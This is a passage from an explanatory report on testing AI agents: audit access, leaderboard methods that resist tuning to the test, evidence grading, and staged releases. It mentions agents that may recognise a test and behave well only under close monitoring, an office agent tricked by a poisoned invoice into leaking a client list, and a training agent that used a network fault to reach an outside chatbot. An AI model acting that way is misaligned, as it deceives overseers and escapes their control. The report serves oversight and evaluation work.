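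The terms limit what Transluce can verify. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

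Transluce says it aims to judge the scope and quality of the tests, not to count trials, and someone who sees only selected tests can't confirm that a register is complete. Apollo Research will have longer than Transluce. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and study models during training, testing and internal use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous access would suit a register because an auditor could see entries as they appear instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

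### Tests that reveal less

A register records how often developers have used a test, but they can still tune an agent to that test. One remedy is to keep the test hidden and reveal as little as possible about each result.

Scores alone can reveal a surprising amount about a test's answers. Suppose a contest has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. An entrant submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, reverses the answers on every sheet that scores below 50%, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet should score about 60%, although the entrant knows nothing about the subject and would get about 50% on new questions.

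Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that resists this attack:

1. Choose a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new entry on the hidden test.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again and reveal nothing else.

Suppose the office company does this with 2,000 hidden scenarios. The first configuration fails 6.3% of them, so the board shows 6%. The second fails 5.4%, which isn't a full percentage point better than 6%, so the board doesn't change. The third fails 4.7%, and the board shows 5%. An engineer making tiny random changes would usually see the same number and learn almost nothing.

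Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays close to the true best, even if entrants choose each entry after seeing the earlier results. For k entries and n test questions, the error is at most about (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. This bound is too loose for a small safety suite. With 40 configurations and 200 scenarios, the expression is about 0.36, or 36 percentage points.

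They also offer a practical version without a fixed step, in which a new entry must beat the old one by more than the estimated noise in the difference between their scores. If two configurations get different verdicts on 10 of the 200 scenarios, the new one would need at least four fewer failures to change the leaderboard.

The reusable holdout, from a 2015 paper of that name by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lets developers study one set of data freely and ask questions about a second, hidden set. It works as follows:

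1. Calculate the score on both the open set and the hidden set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, report the open score, which the developer already knows.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with a little random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The method also adds noise to the threshold, so developers can't find its exact value by trial and error. Developers whose results carry over to the hidden set can ask a great many questions, because only questions that expose overfitting use up the budget.

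This would show the engineer who wrote ten narrow instructions that the fixes had not generalised. The agent would fail none of the open scenarios but 5% of the hidden ones and, with a threshold of two points, the system would report a figure near 5%.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the open and the hidden set, which had 10,000 examples each. When they used an ordinary hidden set repeatedly, they measured 63% accuracy. With their method, the measured accuracy stayed close to 50%.

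Both methods address selection bias and tuning to the test, though the Kaggle results suggest these may be minor problems when the test is large. They don't help when answers have leaked, when the agent recognizes that it is being tested, or when the test differs from live use, because the hidden set can have the same faults as the open one.

They also fit fixed questions much better than an interactive sandbox. A photograph has one label, and a contest can score it without showing anything to the entrant. An agent has to read the poisoned invoice in order to be tested on it. If it runs on the developer's computers, its logs will contain the invoice, and anyone who reads them learns far more than the score. The mathematical guarantees then no longer apply. An outside tester could run the agent and keep the logs, but engineers need to see a dangerous failure to repair it. The company must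 then remove each scenario they see from the hidden set and write a replacement. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh and colleagues suggest rotating hidden scenarios for this reason and publishing the difference between public and private scores.

The reusable holdout can also miss rare failures. If the threshold is two points, it will normally return a perfect score for an agent that passes every open scenario but leaks the client list in 1% of the hidden ones. With a smaller threshold, chance differences between the open and hidden scores would exhaust the budget unless the hidden set were much larger.

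### Claims no stronger than their weakest support

The company could do all of this and still claim too much. Singh and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. They list 15 kinds of evidence that a sandbox can provide, and a reviewer grades each one as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. The reviewer then picks out the kinds that the claim can't do without. The overall grade is the lowest among them:

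support for a claim = lowest grade among the necessary kinds of evidence

Anything with too little public information to grade counts as absent. This rule led to the paper's verdict, mentioned earlier, on the claim that an agent tested with sandboxed tools would be safe with real accounts. The agent in that example had done well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two benchmarks with simulated websites and tools.

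| Kind of evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Complete records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Ability to repeat the test | Strong |
| Tests with hidden malicious instructions | Weak |
| Evidence that consequences in the sandbox match real ones | Weak |
| Evidence that permission checks limit the agent on real accounts | Absent |

Support for the claim is therefore graded absent, and running 10,000 more tasks of the same kind would not change that. If the company showed that the permission checks work, the grade would rise to weak. To raise the grade further, the company would have to improve both of the weak items.

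A safeguard outside the model can change what the company needs to prove. Suppose a program blocks every outgoing message that contains the client list. The claim that the list stays inside the company then depends mainly on that program, so the company has to test whether it detects the list in every format and whether the agent can bypass it. Singh and colleagues warn that a safeguard doesn't automatically raise the grade, and that it gives less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the system it guards. For example, an invoice that fools the agent might also fool a second copy of its model used to approve each message.

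The rule mainly addresses differences between the sandbox and live use. None of the 15 kinds of evidence covers how many configurations the developer tried or deals specifically with whether a model recognises the test, so a reviewer would have to add both. The paper reports no experiment showing that companies following the rule release safer agents. Two reviewers could also disagree about which evidence is necessary, and a company could drop an inconvenient item from the list against the paper's instructions. Even a strong grade is not a probability of safety, because separate grades can miss how weaknesses combine.

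The drawback is that one missing test can block a claim that much other work supports. But the company learns which test to do next, which for the office agent is one that involves real accounts.

### Releasing in stages

AI developers can give an agent to a few people before they give it to everyone, much as a cautious trader tries a new strategy with a small sum and adds money if it does well. Of these procedures, only a limited release can expose all four reasons for a gap, because it measures what the agent does with real work. It can still miss a model that behaves well because it detects unusually close monitoring.

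OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages that a model goes through. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains them. A model starts in research, where OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees then use it for real work, and finally the public does. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move.

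Letting staff use the model greatly increases risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. It then monitors everything the model does for staff, and uses what it learns to decide on public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI strengthened its requirements after the July incident involving Hugging Face.

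Governments can also ask for staged releases. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer.

The failure rate the company wants to rule out determines how long each stage should last. The table applies the 3/n rule to the office agent and shows how often an agent that leaks the client list once in 1,000 tasks would complete each stage without a leak.

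| Stage | Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the leaky agent gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few employees, with every action reviewed | 300 | 1% | 74% |
| The whole company | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| A few customers | 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| A tenth of all customers | 300,000 | 0.001% | Almost zero |

Each stage is ten times as large as the one before. After 300 clean tasks, a failure rate of 1% is still possible, and at that rate the next 3,000 tasks would bring about 30 failures. If each stage were only twice as large as the last, the next 600 tasks would bring about six, but reaching 300,000 tasks would take ten doublings instead of three tenfold increases.

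The numbers also depend on the company noticing every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the company needs 6,000 tasks with no detected failures to support a bound of 0.1%. If it notices every failure but decides in advance to tolerate one, it needs about 4,700 tasks for the same bound.

Live trials can bring back selection bias. Suppose the company patches the agent after each leak and restarts the 3,000-task stage. If the patches do nothing and the agent still leaks once in 1,000 tasks, it has a 40% chance of at least one run without a leak in ten attempts. The company should therefore enter abandoned live stages in the register too.

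The tasks also change from stage to stage. Employees rarely attack their own company's agent, so a clean record with them gives no useful bound on what a hostile stranger could make it do. Public release exposes the agent to people who deliberately try to cause harm, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI adds safeguards against them at that point.

A small stage limits harm only if the company can stop the agent quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. The company has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to decide to give it. At 1,000 tasks an hour, an office agent would complete 2,500 more tasks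 during a 2.5-hour delay.

### Why live trials cannot settle catastrophic risks

A trader who stakes a small sum without borrowing can lose only that sum, but giving an agent to only a few users doesn't limit the damage from its worst mistake. If the agent has access to the company's whole archive, the first employee who tries the agent could cause all of the archive to be lost.

Bounding the rate of a rare catastrophe would also take a very large trial. To bound it at one in ten million tasks, the company would need to run 30 million tasks without one, which would take 82 years at 1,000 tasks a day. A large AI developer might run that many in days, but if the true rate were one in ten million, they would cause three catastrophes on average. Three failures might be acceptable in exchange for the information if each were only a clumsy email, but a trial for catastrophes could cause the very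 harm it was meant to rule out.

Even 30 million clean tasks might not be enough, because copies of one configuration don't fail independently. A new attack or a software update could make thousands of them fail at once, even if all their earlier tasks were clean.

Developers can still learn from near misses, such as an agent's attempts to send a file that a filter then blocks. Near misses happen more often than disasters and do less harm, though the worst failures may happen without any near misses first. The company can also withhold the access that would make a disaster possible, such as permission to delete the backups, so that it doesn't need to estimate how often the office agent would delete them.
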